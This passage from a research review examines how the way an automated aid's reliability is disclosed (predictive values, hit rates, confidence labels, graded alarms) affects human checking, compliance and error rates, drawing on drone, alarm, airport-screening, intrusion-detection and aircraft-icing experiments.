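Du and colleagues measured reliance on silence as the share of silences after which a student neither checked the photographs nor reported a threat. They measured compliance as the share of alarms after which a student reported a threat without checking the photographs. The table shows both measures next to the figures the students had seen.

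| Detector and disclosure | Figure most relevant to silences | Silences left unchecked | Figure most relevant to alarms | Alarms reported unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable, overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 74% | 32% |
| Less reliable, predictive values | 92% | 84% | 54% | 18% |
| Less reliable, hit and correct rejection rates | 69% | 38% | 87% | 33% |
| More reliable, overall accuracy | 90% | 80% | 90% | 58% |
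| More reliable, predictive values | 97% | 91% | 78% | 48% |
| More reliable, hit and correct rejection rates | 89% | 60% | 93% | 55% |

How often students checked silences depended heavily on which reliability figures they knew. With the less reliable detector, students who knew the predictive values left 84% of silences unchecked, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. With the more reliable detector, the predictive values still led to significantly more reliance than the hit and correct rejection rates.

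The groups did not differ significantly in compliance or in ratings of trust. The differences in compliance were in the direction that theory predicts, since students who knew that only 54% of the alarms were right reported the fewest alarms without checking them.

Success at finding threats differed little among the three groups. With the less reliable detector, accuracy was 84% in the group given the detector's overall accuracy, 86% in the group given predictive values and 85% in the group given hit and correct rejection rates. With the more reliable detector, all three groups were within a point or so of 90%, the detector's accuracy on its own. The students' checking added 10 to 12 percentage points to the accuracy of the less reliable detector but almost nothing to that of the more reliable one.

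The benefit appeared in the tracking task, which had no automation. Students told the hit and correct rejection rates tracked worst, because they spent the most time looking at photographs when the detector had stayed silent. Averaged over the two detectors, tracking scores were about 7.4 out of 10 for students told predictive values, 7.3 for those told overall accuracy and 6.5 for those told hit and correct rejection rates. On the two tasks combined, the first two groups each scored higher than the third, and the small difference between those two groups was not significant.

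Predictive values thus made people rely more on the detector and freed their attention for other work. That is useful when the other work matters, but it is different from helping people catch more of the detector's mistakes.

### Why predictive values may have produced more reliance

Du and colleagues had predicted this order because predictive values are the most direct of the three kinds of number and hit rates are the least direct. The students had to guess the base rate to use hit and correct rejection rates, because Du and colleagues, like the earlier experimenters, did not disclose it.

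Their figures are consistent with people mistaking one rate for another. A student who read the 69% correct rejection rate as the chance that a silence was right, when the true chance was 92%, would distrust silences, as this group did. A student who read the 87% hit rate as the chance that an alarm was right, when the true chance was 54%, would trust alarms too much. This group did report more alarms without checking them than the group with predictive values, but the difference was not significant.

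Students may instead have responded to the size of the percentage and paid little attention to what it was a percentage of. This simpler explanation fits the results for silences equally well. Within each detector, groups that saw higher figures left more silences unchecked. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because with this detector and this base rate the most direct figure for silences was also the largest.

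An experimenter could test whether people understand these figures or only respond to their size by using a detector whose correct rejection rate is higher than its negative predictive value. If threats were common and the detector often missed them, for instance, it might stay silent in 95% of harmless cases, while only 70% of the cases in which it stayed silent were harmless. Under either explanation, people shown the predictive value would check silent cases more often, so the difference would appear in the group shown the correct rejection rate. Members of that group who worked out what the rate implied would check about as often as people shown the predictive value, while those who took it at face value would check far too little.

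Du and colleagues proposed two relevant changes to their design. The first is to tell people the base rate along with the hit and correct rejection rates, to see whether they can then use those rates. A student who knew that 15 of 50 trials contained a threat would have enough information to calculate the predictive values, but research on Bayesian reasoning suggests that few would manage it in ten seconds while steering a drone. The second is to replace the percentages with natural frequencies, such as "24 of every 26 silences are right".

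They also recommend that designers avoid presenting hit and correct rejection rates directly. But every group in their experiment saw some number, so it shows only that these rates served students worse than the alternatives tested. Students who saw no number might have done even worse, or just as well. The lack of such a group also limits the favourable results, because we can't tell how much of the 84% reliance on silence was due to the predictive values.

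### Whether more reliance was better

Du and colleagues describe the extra reliance as more appropriate, using the predictive values as the gold standard. They reason that if 92% of silences are right, a student should leave 92% of them unchecked. The group that saw predictive values came closest, leaving 84% unchecked.

This standard has the same flaw as opening 16 of every 100 flagged bags, because a student can't tell which silences are misses. If all 26 silences of the less reliable detector look alike, the student should check either all of them or none, depending on the effort of a check and the harm of a missed threat.

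In this experiment, students earned up to ten points per trial for tracking and up to five for detection. Correctly staying silent earned the full five points. A correct report earned five points minus half a point for each second it took, and a wrong decision earned nothing. In a pilot study with ten people, the average tracking score was 8.8 when people only tracked and 5.1 when they also had to detect threats. Looking at the photographs once therefore lost a person roughly 3.7 tracking points.

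Looking at a photograph gained less than that. The less reliable detector missed a threat in two of 26 silent trials, so checking the photograph after a silence gained at most 0.4 points on average. Eleven of its 24 alarms were false, so checking after an alarm gained at most 2.3. By this estimate, a student who never looked at a photograph and always followed the detector would have scored about 12.4 points per trial with the less reliable detector, assuming the student tracked as well as people in the pilot and took a second to press the button. The best of the three groups averaged 11.0.

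The experiment rewarded complete deference to an aid that was wrong in a quarter of cases. This happened because Du and colleagues, who were studying how people divide their effort, deliberately set the points so that neither task would be worth favouring over the other. Under that scoring, showing people a number that makes them more likely to stop checking will look helpful. The students checked far more than the points justified, and some told the experimenters that tracking was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs.

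Checking when the less reliable detector stayed silent would be worthwhile if finding a missed threat earned more than about 48 points (3.7 × 13), nearly ten times what the experiment offered. For the more reliable detector, which missed one threat in 32 silences, the threshold would be about 118 points. An airport would value finding a missed bomb far more than either, so the predictive values that improved students' scores could leave more bombs undiscovered there.

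The experiment was poorly suited to detecting this drawback. If the students' checks were spread evenly over the silences, those given predictive values would have overlooked about 1.7 of the less reliable detector's two missed threats, compared with 0.8 for those given hit and correct rejection rates, a difference of about one omission error in 50 trials. The group given predictive values also reported fewer alarms without checking them, which would have prevented between one and two commission errors. Du and colleagues report total accuracy, in which these two changes would roughly cancel out, and do not count missed threats separately from false reports.

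Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be even more useful when targets are rarer, because the aid will then be silent most of the time and people can skip more unnecessary checks. They are right about the attention saved. But at a very low base rate, even a mediocre detector would have a negative predictive value of 99.9%, and showing people that figure would give them a reason to stop looking for the targets it misses.

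The photographs also limit the result. The threat was a person and nothing else in them resembled one, so students who looked could easily tell whether a threat was present. The experiment therefore tested whether people looked. It reveals little about people who look at the evidence but defer to the aid anyway, or who look and cannot tell whether it is right, as happens when an officer compares a suspect with a stranger who has the same face shape and hairline.

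### Being told a rate and experiencing it

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave some participants false reliability figures, whereas the experiments described so far used only true ones. Participants did two tasks at once with automation that was 75% reliable. The researchers told one group it was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. One experiment lasted two days and a second lasted four. Since the automation was identical for everyone, any difference between the groups had to come from the stated figure.

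Participants' initial expectations matched the reliability figures they were given. Those falsely told 90% corrected their expectations, and after the first day their estimates did not differ from the automation's true reliability. Those falsely told 60% still underestimated it at the end of both experiments. One possible reason is that errors stand out more than successes, so experience corrects an overstatement faster than an understatement.

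What people were told about the automation's reliability had little effect on how they used it, even though the highest and lowest stated figures differed by 30 percentage points. The groups showed few differences in compliance or in reliance on the automation's silence, and use generally stayed level or rose as people gained experience. The lowest figure did still affect people's opinion of the automation after four days. This evidence suggests that an organisation that exaggerated a tool's error rate to keep its reviewers alert would give them a lasting poor opinion of the tool without much changing how they used it.

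This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that disclosure did correct reliance, but the experiments made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared giving people a true figure with giving them none, for an aid whose "unknown" response people found hard to interpret, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers compared different figures. A rough idea of what a response means may help people, and a more exact one may then add little. The combat identification experiment is consistent with this, since people's beliefs about the aid's accuracy there also correlated only weakly with their reliance on it.

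Psychologists speak of a description-experience gap when people decide differently after reading the odds than after learning them by trial. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues apply the idea to software that warns of phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal information. They point out that most experimenters have let people discover an aid's reliability by using it, whereas in real life they can often be told. In their experiment, some people learn how reliable the warnings are from a description and others from using the system. The researchers measure trust, compliance with the warnings and the quality of people's decisions. The conference abstract describes this plan and gives no results.

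Experience is a poor guide to a tool's reliability when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 cases. If it is wrong in 2%, the chance is about the same for the first 50. Reviewers who are given a printed error rate know it from the first day, though it may not keep them checking as seeing an error did in the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

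Experience with a tool also shows people how reliable it is only if they find out when it was wrong. Du and colleagues told their students after every ten-second trial whether their decision was correct. They suggest that trust may not have differed between the groups because students judged the detector by its true performance, which was the same for all of them, although the single trust scale may also have been too crude to detect a difference. A police officer may not learn for months, or ever, that a candidate was the wrong man. The printed rate could be almost the only information the officer has about the software's errors, so it might influence the officer more than it influenced the students, who had a running score.

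## Laboratory experiments on alarms that are often false

Even a good tool can raise mostly false alarms when targets are rare, as the baggage example showed. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an estimate that up to 99% of alarms are false for software that looks for intruders on computer networks.

A reviewer who knows that alarms are often false has a reason to check each one before acting on it, but may also stop responding and so miss true alarms, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond slowly to later ones or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that participants in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty,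 Swets and colleagues, 1995) mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were right but slowly when only 25% were.

### Matching the rate, or answering all or none

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested alarm systems that were right 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were right, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. According to *A Controlled Experiment*, experimenters in this line of research told participants what percentage of alarms would be right.

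Probability matching makes people less accurate if they can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all is right 70 times, while someone who matches the rate by answering 30 at random catches nine true alarms on average, answers 21 false ones and is right only 58 times. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, by Ellerby and Tunney, describes a general human tendency to spread choices across options even when this reduces the total reward. A stated predictive value might encourage matching by giving reviewers a percentage to aim for.

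Manzey and colleagues examined these patterns in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. An automatic quality control system showed a red light for containers it judged faulty and a green light for the rest. Students could send a container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. The system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the base rate of faulty containers from about 5% to about 82%, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of alarms were correct. Each student worked with only one of these five alarm accuracy rates.

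The students learned the rate from both feedback and description. During 100 practice trials, a buzzer sounded whenever they made a wrong decision. The experimenters then showed them the system's true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. The buzzer was off in the main trials. Because every student received both kinds of information, the experiments show how people respond to a rate they know, but not how much the printed figures contributed to that response.

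In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 70 or 90% of the time answered almost all of them, while those whose alarms were right 10% of the time answered only 16%. On average, the students whose alarms were right at most half the time appeared to be matching probabilities almost perfectly. But the average concealed three different strategies among these 35 students:

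- Sixteen ignored more than 90% of alarms.
- Sixteen answered some and ignored others. They averaged 20, 47 and 66% when 10, 30 and 50% of alarms were right.
- Three answered practically every alarm.

The students with mixed responses answered more alarms than they would have under probability matching, although at 30% the difference could have been due to chance. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm completely, and so compromised.

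### When ignoring alarms is rational

The experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally, so students who could not check whether an alarm was right scored best by ignoring every alarm if fewer than half were right and answering every alarm if more than half were. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, ordering chemicals, and students whose alarms were right at most half the time ordered more of them.

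Real harms are seldom equal. When alarms look alike and can't be checked, answering them is worthwhile if

positive predictive value × harm of a miss > (1 − positive predictive value) × harm of a false alarm

If 30% of alarms are right, responding to an alarm is better than ignoring it only if missing a fault is more than 2.3 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. If 10% are right, a miss has to be more than nine times as bad, and if 1% are right, more than 99 times. A plant operator who ignores all alarms when 10% are right makes the correct decision nine times in ten but misses every fault the system has found.

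Where misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend that organisations require operators to respond to every alarm. Airlines already do this for cockpit collision warnings. The people who set such a rule take the alarm's predictive value into account, instead of operators doing so each time an alarm sounds.

### What checking changes

In their other three experiments, Manzey and colleagues tested a remedy they call "alarm validity information". This means data with which a person can check a particular alarm, not a statement of how often alarms are valid. In the second experiment, 80 students could open a picture of the heat distribution in a container, which always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals.

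Access to this picture nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. No student ignored more than 90% of alarms, and only two of the students for whom 10% or 30% of alarms were right ignored more than half in the second part of the experiment. Checking was the most common response in every condition where up to 70% of alarms were right. Students accepted the risk of a false alarm more readily than the risk of a miss. They often answered without checking when 90% of alarms were right, but rarely dismissed an alarm without checking when only 10% were. As a result, their decisions after an alarm were correct 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were right, compared with 87% when 90% were.

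Manzey and colleagues call some of this "over-checking" because it took time from the other task. Their scoring rules allow a rough estimate of whether the checking was worthwhile. When 10% of alarms were right, a student could expect about 42 alarms per 100 containers, four of them true. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so catching those four instead of ignoring every alarm was worth 16 points. Across the three conditions in which at most half of alarms were right, students placed about 14 fewer orders than students in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. At 10%, then, students gained roughly as many points from checking as they lost on orders. At 30%, catching the 14 or so true alarms was worth about 56 points, clearly more than the loss.

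In the third experiment, with 60 students, a check required two readings and took about 14 seconds. Students checked somewhat less, but the pattern across the five rates stayed the same. Workload had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, which gave another 60 students a third task, replacing coolant in parts of the plant. When 10% of alarms were right, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that condition ignored more than 90%. When 70% were right, students usually answered without checking. At 30% and 50%, checking was still the most common response.

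A reviewer who knows that most alarms are false may therefore check them carefully on a quiet day and dismiss them on a busy one. The students also had a check that was always right, which an officer comparing lookalikes does not have.

### Effects on silences

False alarms can also affect how people treat a tool's silences. The psychologist Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance on silence, expected compliance to depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on silence to depend on the negative predictive value. Manzey and colleagues found this pattern. In their first experiment, students accepted almost all green lights when at least 86% of them were right, regardless of how many alarms were false.

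Once students could check the lights, small differences in accuracy affected how often they did. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when 98% were right, but about 40% of them when 93% were right. In the fourth experiment, which had the extra task, they checked only 9% of green lights when 93% were right.

Other experiments found that false alarms also affect how people respond when an aid is silent (Meyer and colleagues, 2014; Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007; both cited in Schuler, 2024, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*). Dixon's team compared an aid whose only errors were false alarms with one whose only errors were missed targets. Misses affected how much people relied on the aid's silence, while false alarms affected both that and how much they complied with its alarms. People using the aid with false alarms also did worse on a tracking task than people with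 no aid. Reviewers who are told that most alarms are false may therefore start to doubt the tool's silences too, even though a low base rate makes silences more likely to be right.

### A stated rate compared with evidence about the case

In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity and Alarm System*, Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996) had a hundred students respond to alarms while performing a tracking task. Some students received information beforehand about the alarm system's reliability. Some also received information, as each alarm sounded, about whether it was valid.

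Students who had prior information about the alarms' reliability answered more alarms than those who did not. Students who had information about individual alarms answered fewer, but their responses were more appropriate. The abstract does not report that prior information about reliability made responses more appropriate.

Manzey and colleagues report that access to case information also helped participants tell true alarms from false ones in a 2005 experiment by Bustamante, in which only 18% of alarms were true. They describe a review by Bliss of his own experiments, in which up to 52% of participants answered nearly all or nearly no alarms when they could not check them, compared with at most 12% when they could.

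In a dissertation, Schuler compared people who saw reliability figures with people who saw none, a comparison missing from the drone experiment by Du and colleagues. Both groups searched images for threats while performing a tracking task, and received feedback after every trial. Those who saw the figures adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. When feedback is immediate, showing people the rate may mainly save them some of the time they would need to learn it themselves.

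### Airport screeners

Most of these participants were students, who had no professional duty to catch anything. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images of cabin bags. Software drew red frames around areas that might contain explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag held a threat. Figures for the three simulated systems appear in *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the security research organisation CASRA.

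| System | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to current equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

True alarms made up 30% of the total, and the screeners followed about the same percentage of all alarms. Screeners can match this percentage with very different accuracy. One who followed all the true alarms and no others would make no errors, while one who followed 30% of alarms at random would dismiss 70% of the true ones. The screeners in the experiment performed between these two levels, since they followed true alarms more often than false ones.

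Screeners were much better at finding complete bombs, which have recognisable parts such as wires and a detonator, than explosive material on its own, which often looks like a harmless lump. They found between 79 and 88% of complete bombs, depending on the system. With the system similar to current equipment, they ignored about half of the true alarms for explosive material on its own. If they had followed every alarm, they would have caught the 86% of explosives that the software flagged.

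Screeners most needed the software in these cases, because their own inspection was least informative. A screener who sees a harmless-looking lump and knows that most alarms are false has two reasons to dismiss the alarm. The high share of false alarms is a sound reason, but the lump's appearance is a weak one if real explosives also look harmless.

CASRA attributes the effect to screeners' experience of false alarms and doesn't mention telling them a rate, so the experiment doesn't test disclosure. It does show what trained people may do once they realise that most alarms are false. An accurate figure for an airport would be even more discouraging than 30%. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% of X-ray images at a checkpoint contain explosives, counting the simulated threats used in tests. At that base rate, only about 4 to 8% of the alarms from the system similar to current equipment would be correct.

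The benefit of screeners' dismissals was that they cleared most false alarms. The system that flagged 20% of harmless bags led to hardly more unnecessary searches than those that flagged 5%. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags by hand, but feasible to search 5% without extra staff. For systems whose alarms are right less than half the time, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions, and CASRA specifies that screeners should send every flagged bag for a second search. That requires a low enough false alarm rate or more staff, and telling screeners the predictive value does not lower the false alarm rate or add staff.

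### Intrusion alarms without feedback

*A Controlled Experiment* reports a network security experiment in which participants were not told the false alarm rate and got no feedback during the main task. Participants came mainly from computing courses and mailing lists at an American university. They judged alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. They could consult a guide to travel times and innocent explanations before passing each alarm to a senior analyst or dismissing it. Half of the 50 alarms were false for 25 participants, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for another 26.

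Participants in the second group still passed on most true alarms, with a median of 86% compared with 83% in the first group. However, their mean was lower, at 69% compared with 78%, and each of them saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment can't rule out a real decline in the share passed on. The second group also took about 40% longer. One of its members reported passing on many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Like the students with the heat picture, these participants could examine each case, and they had no competing task.

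Of the alarms that the second group passed on, a median of 33% were true, compared with 80% for the first group. *A Controlled Experiment* treats this as a decline in performance and suggests that the first group had learned to recognise false alarms by seeing more true ones. The difference in base rates alone could explain the gap. Based on the average scores, the first group passed on about 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones. If the second group had passed on true and false alarms at the same rates, about 31% of the alarms it passed on would have been true. Overall, the two groups judged 75% and 76% of alarms correctly.

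Practice with true alarms may still matter. *A Controlled Experiment* cites a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues in which some participants trained on alarms that were right 52% of the time and others on alarms that were right 12% of the time. Both groups then judged a set of alarms of which 32% were right. The group trained on more true alarms caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

### Graded alarms

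Likelihood alarms use several levels, such as "danger" and "warning", instead of the same red light for every suspected target. The levels give reviewers some indication of which alarms deserve attention.

Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which six students completed about 8,000 trials. Four-level alarms worked better than two-level alarms only when the students' other task was difficult. Manzey and colleagues cite later work in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information to check.

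In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) tested graded alarms in simulated subway security. Participants searched images of bags for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. Before they began, Zhou told them the software's overall accuracy (70, 80 or 90%), but not its predictive values. In one block of 100 images, the software displayed "danger" or "safe". In another, it could also display "warning" or "possible safe" for less certain classifications.

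The extra levels added information about how likely an image was to contain a forbidden item. At 70% accuracy, half of the images marked "danger" by the two-level system contained one, compared with 69% of those marked "danger" and 41% of those marked "warning" by the four-level system. At 90% accuracy, the figures were 79% for "danger" with two levels, and 89% for "danger" and 43% for "warning" with four.

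Participants didn't perform reliably better with graded alarms, despite the extra information. When the software was 70 or 80% accurate, sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the two displays. At 90%, it was significantly lower with graded alarms, averaging 1.87, while the software alone would have scored 2.56. With two-level alarms at that accuracy, participants scored about 11% above the software alone. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when the software was nearly always right, and recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems and two-level alarms for more accurate ones.

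The recommendation goes further than the evidence, because graded alarms showed no significant advantage at any accuracy. Each accuracy group had only six people. Zhou also excluded one participant for scoring below the software, which makes it harder to judge how often people do worse than the tool they supervise. If the decline at 90% accuracy is real, participants must have used the extra messages badly, since they could have reproduced the two-level alarm by treating "warning" as "danger" and "possible safe" as "safe".

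## Simulator experiments that show the aid's confidence case by case

Some designers of aids for pilots and vehicle operators have gone beyond graded alarms and displayed the aid's confidence in each piece of advice. Unlike an overall error rate, this could show operators when to doubt the aid's advice. The most realistic tests come from research on aircraft icing.

### Icing advice as a status and as a command

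Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a breakdown of the airflow over the wing or the tail. The pilot needs to know which has stalled, because the recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tail stall the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. But a pilot can't always see the tail, especially at night.

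Bragg and colleagues were developing an aid that would infer the effect of ice from how the aircraft was flying. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples to combine many sensor readings into one estimate. One member of the team, Sarter, published an experiment with Schroeder in 2001 that tested how pilots would use such an aid.

Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight involved tail ice and four had no ice. Nine pilots flew without advice, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. The displays were right 70% of the time.

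Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% when they had an aid and it was right, and 89% when they had an aid and it was wrong. If those rates held across all the approaches, pilots with an aid stalled on about 39%, more often than pilots without one. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to bring that down to 30%. The students in Skitka's study did better overall with their monitor than without it, but that monitor handled 88 of 100 events correctly.

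Wrong information did the most damage when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, which may make it easier to notice that the diagnosis is wrong. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for commands when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if the response is sometimes wrong. They favour status displays when a wrong action would do serious harm or the pilot has time to think.

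### Updated confidence compared with an overall rate

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots the icing aid's confidence would help them decide when to follow it. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives as 70%. The other group saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence. According to Price, it showed the trend over the current approach and the previous four.

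Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. The two recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who has acted on a wrong diagnosis often needs to reverse. Price adds that pilots who knew only the overall rate made about twice as many errors, and followed the aid more often when they should not have, especially under high workload.

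The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is surprising because McGuirl and Sarter had told the other group the aid's overall reliability. Perhaps those pilots gave more weight to the failures they remembered than to the figure they were told, but the published summary does not give the direction of their errors.

The experiment compared updated confidence with an overall rate alone. No group used the aid without reliability information, so the result can't show whether knowing the overall rate reduced or increased stalls. The graph also combined the aid's current confidence with its recent history, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

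The aid's confidence was an unusually strong cue to its accuracy in this experiment. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. If the choice is between wing ice and tail ice, the opposite of the low-confidence advice is right 75% of the time.

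An example with rounded figures shows how much a pilot could gain from this cue alone. Suppose the aid has high confidence on 20 of 28 approaches and is right on 18 of them, and has low confidence on the other eight and is right on two. A pilot who always follows the aid makes eight errors. A pilot who follows high-confidence advice and does the opposite of low-confidence advice makes four, two by following wrong diagnoses and two by rejecting right ones. This halves the errors, much as the updated display did according to Price. The real display also had a middle level of confidence, which the example leaves out.

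Tatasciore and colleagues say that pilots commonly reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. In the example, a pilot who followed this rule and ignored the aircraft would tell the aid's wrong diagnoses from its right ones with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this simple rule, which suited this aid. The reversals suggest that pilots also responded to how the aircraft behaved.

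Because the participants were instructor pilots, this is stronger evidence about working professionals than most of the laboratory experiments provide. The pilots knew how an aircraft should respond to the controls and had been trained to recover it when it did not. The task also kept them busy, as real flying does. The researchers measured the pilots' opinions of the aid but also counted stalls, which are the closest of this report's three outcomes to a final decision with consequences.

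However, 15 pilots per group is too few to estimate the benefit precisely. At 70% reliability, the aid would also have been wrong on about eight of the 28 approaches. Such frequent failures may have kept these pilots checking, as a single early error did for students in the space-capsule experiment. A pilot who has seen no failures in two years may stop looking at the confidence graph.

In the icing experiment, some equipment failed once per session, and Price reports that every pilot in both groups missed the failure. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display placed no extra burden on attention. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

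### Confidence without an overall benefit

Unlike the icing experiment, the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues compared people who saw the aid's confidence with people who did not. In it, 131 students assigned uninhabited vehicles to search missions. For each mission, they compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, while allowing for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle, and students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. They then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

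The aid was right on 75% of missions. The researchers told all the students that it was "only reasonably reliable", without giving this figure. For 67 students, the aid labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and their training explained that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The counts for each block of 100 missions show that the labels were accurate.

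| Label | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 |

The labels did not help overall. Students who saw them accepted 89% of correct recommendations and rejected 72% of wrong ones, compared with 88% and 73% for students who did not. In both groups, students followed an average of about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations per block. Decision times, perceived workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

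Yet students did use the labels, as a comparison within the group that saw them makes clear.

| Label | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |

Students followed advice less readily and took longer when the label was "somewhat confident". They rejected more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones. Their sensitivity was about the same under both labels, so only their response bias had changed. The labels also made them less likely to catch the few errors the aid made when it was highly confident.

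This result differs from the icing result largely because the low-confidence advice was right more often. Rejecting such advice helped the pilots because it was usually wrong. The low-confidence advice given to the students was right 60% of the time, so a student who rejected all of it and accepted the rest would have got 65 of 100 missions right, ten fewer than by accepting everything. It made sense to require stronger contrary evidence before rejecting "highly confident" advice than before rejecting "somewhat confident" advice.

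Signal detection theory suggests that even perfect use of the labels would have improved the students' accuracy only slightly. An improvement that small is hard to achieve or detect. The students' sensitivity was about 2, and someone with that sensitivity who always set the best threshold would get about 87% of missions right without the labels and 89% with them.

The students also needed the aid less than the pilots did. In practice missions without it, they chose the right vehicle 82 to 84% of the time. With the aid, they were right about 84 or 85% of the time, whether or not they saw its confidence. On "somewhat confident" missions, they were right about 82% of the time, far more often than the aid alone (60%). On "highly confident" missions, they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than the aid (90%), because they rejected right advice more often than they caught wrong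 advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest the result may also have occurred because the students had no other task. Graded alarms had helped in earlier experiments where people also had a second task. A cue about where to look helps someone more when they can't check everything, such as a pilot flying an approach. Bartlett and McCarley also found no benefit in two earlier experiments, in which people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid.

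The researchers assigned the labels based only on whether the advice was right, not on how hard the mission was for a person. Real tools may be less confident on the same cases that people find hard. A blurred photograph can lower a face recognition system's confidence and also make the faces harder for an officer to compare. Reviewers might then look longer at the low-confidence cases without catching as many errors as the students did.

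Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much students could see of the aid's calculations. A fuller display showed which vehicle the aid rated best on each measure and how it had adjusted for the conditions, so students could spot a factor it had missed or miscalculated. With this display, students accepted more of the correct advice, about 91% compared with 86%, and decided faster. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even when the display also showed the aid's confidence.

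Telling people an aid's overall reliability can make such evidence less useful. In a related experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people learned the aid's reliability before each block of missions. Showing them how the aid worked out its advice helped them reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks. They still tended to accept wrong advice in the high-reliability blocks, perhaps because they examined the aid's working less closely there.

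### How the display presents confidence

If people ignore or misread the aid's confidence, a better format might help. Price first measured how quickly people could read different formats. Thirty young adults identified whether a display meant 25, 50 or 75% confidence while they played a game of matching coloured blocks. The displays included numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, labelled scales and cartoon faces that ranged from sad to happy. People read a pie chart with a number on it in 1.6 seconds on average, compared with about 2 seconds for a pie chart alone and 1.9 for a face.

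In a second experiment, another 100 young adults chose prescription drug insurance from tables of 15 plans. An aid suggested a plan for each of 60 decisions, and participants had 45 seconds to accept it, reject it or look at other likely answers first. Four groups saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart with a number, a labelled scale or a face. A fifth group saw no confidence information.

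The format did not affect participants' trust ratings or how they treated the aid's suggestions. The groups that saw confidence information also did no better than the group that saw none. Price doubts whether participants used the information at all, and recommends that designers compare any such display with no display before installing it.

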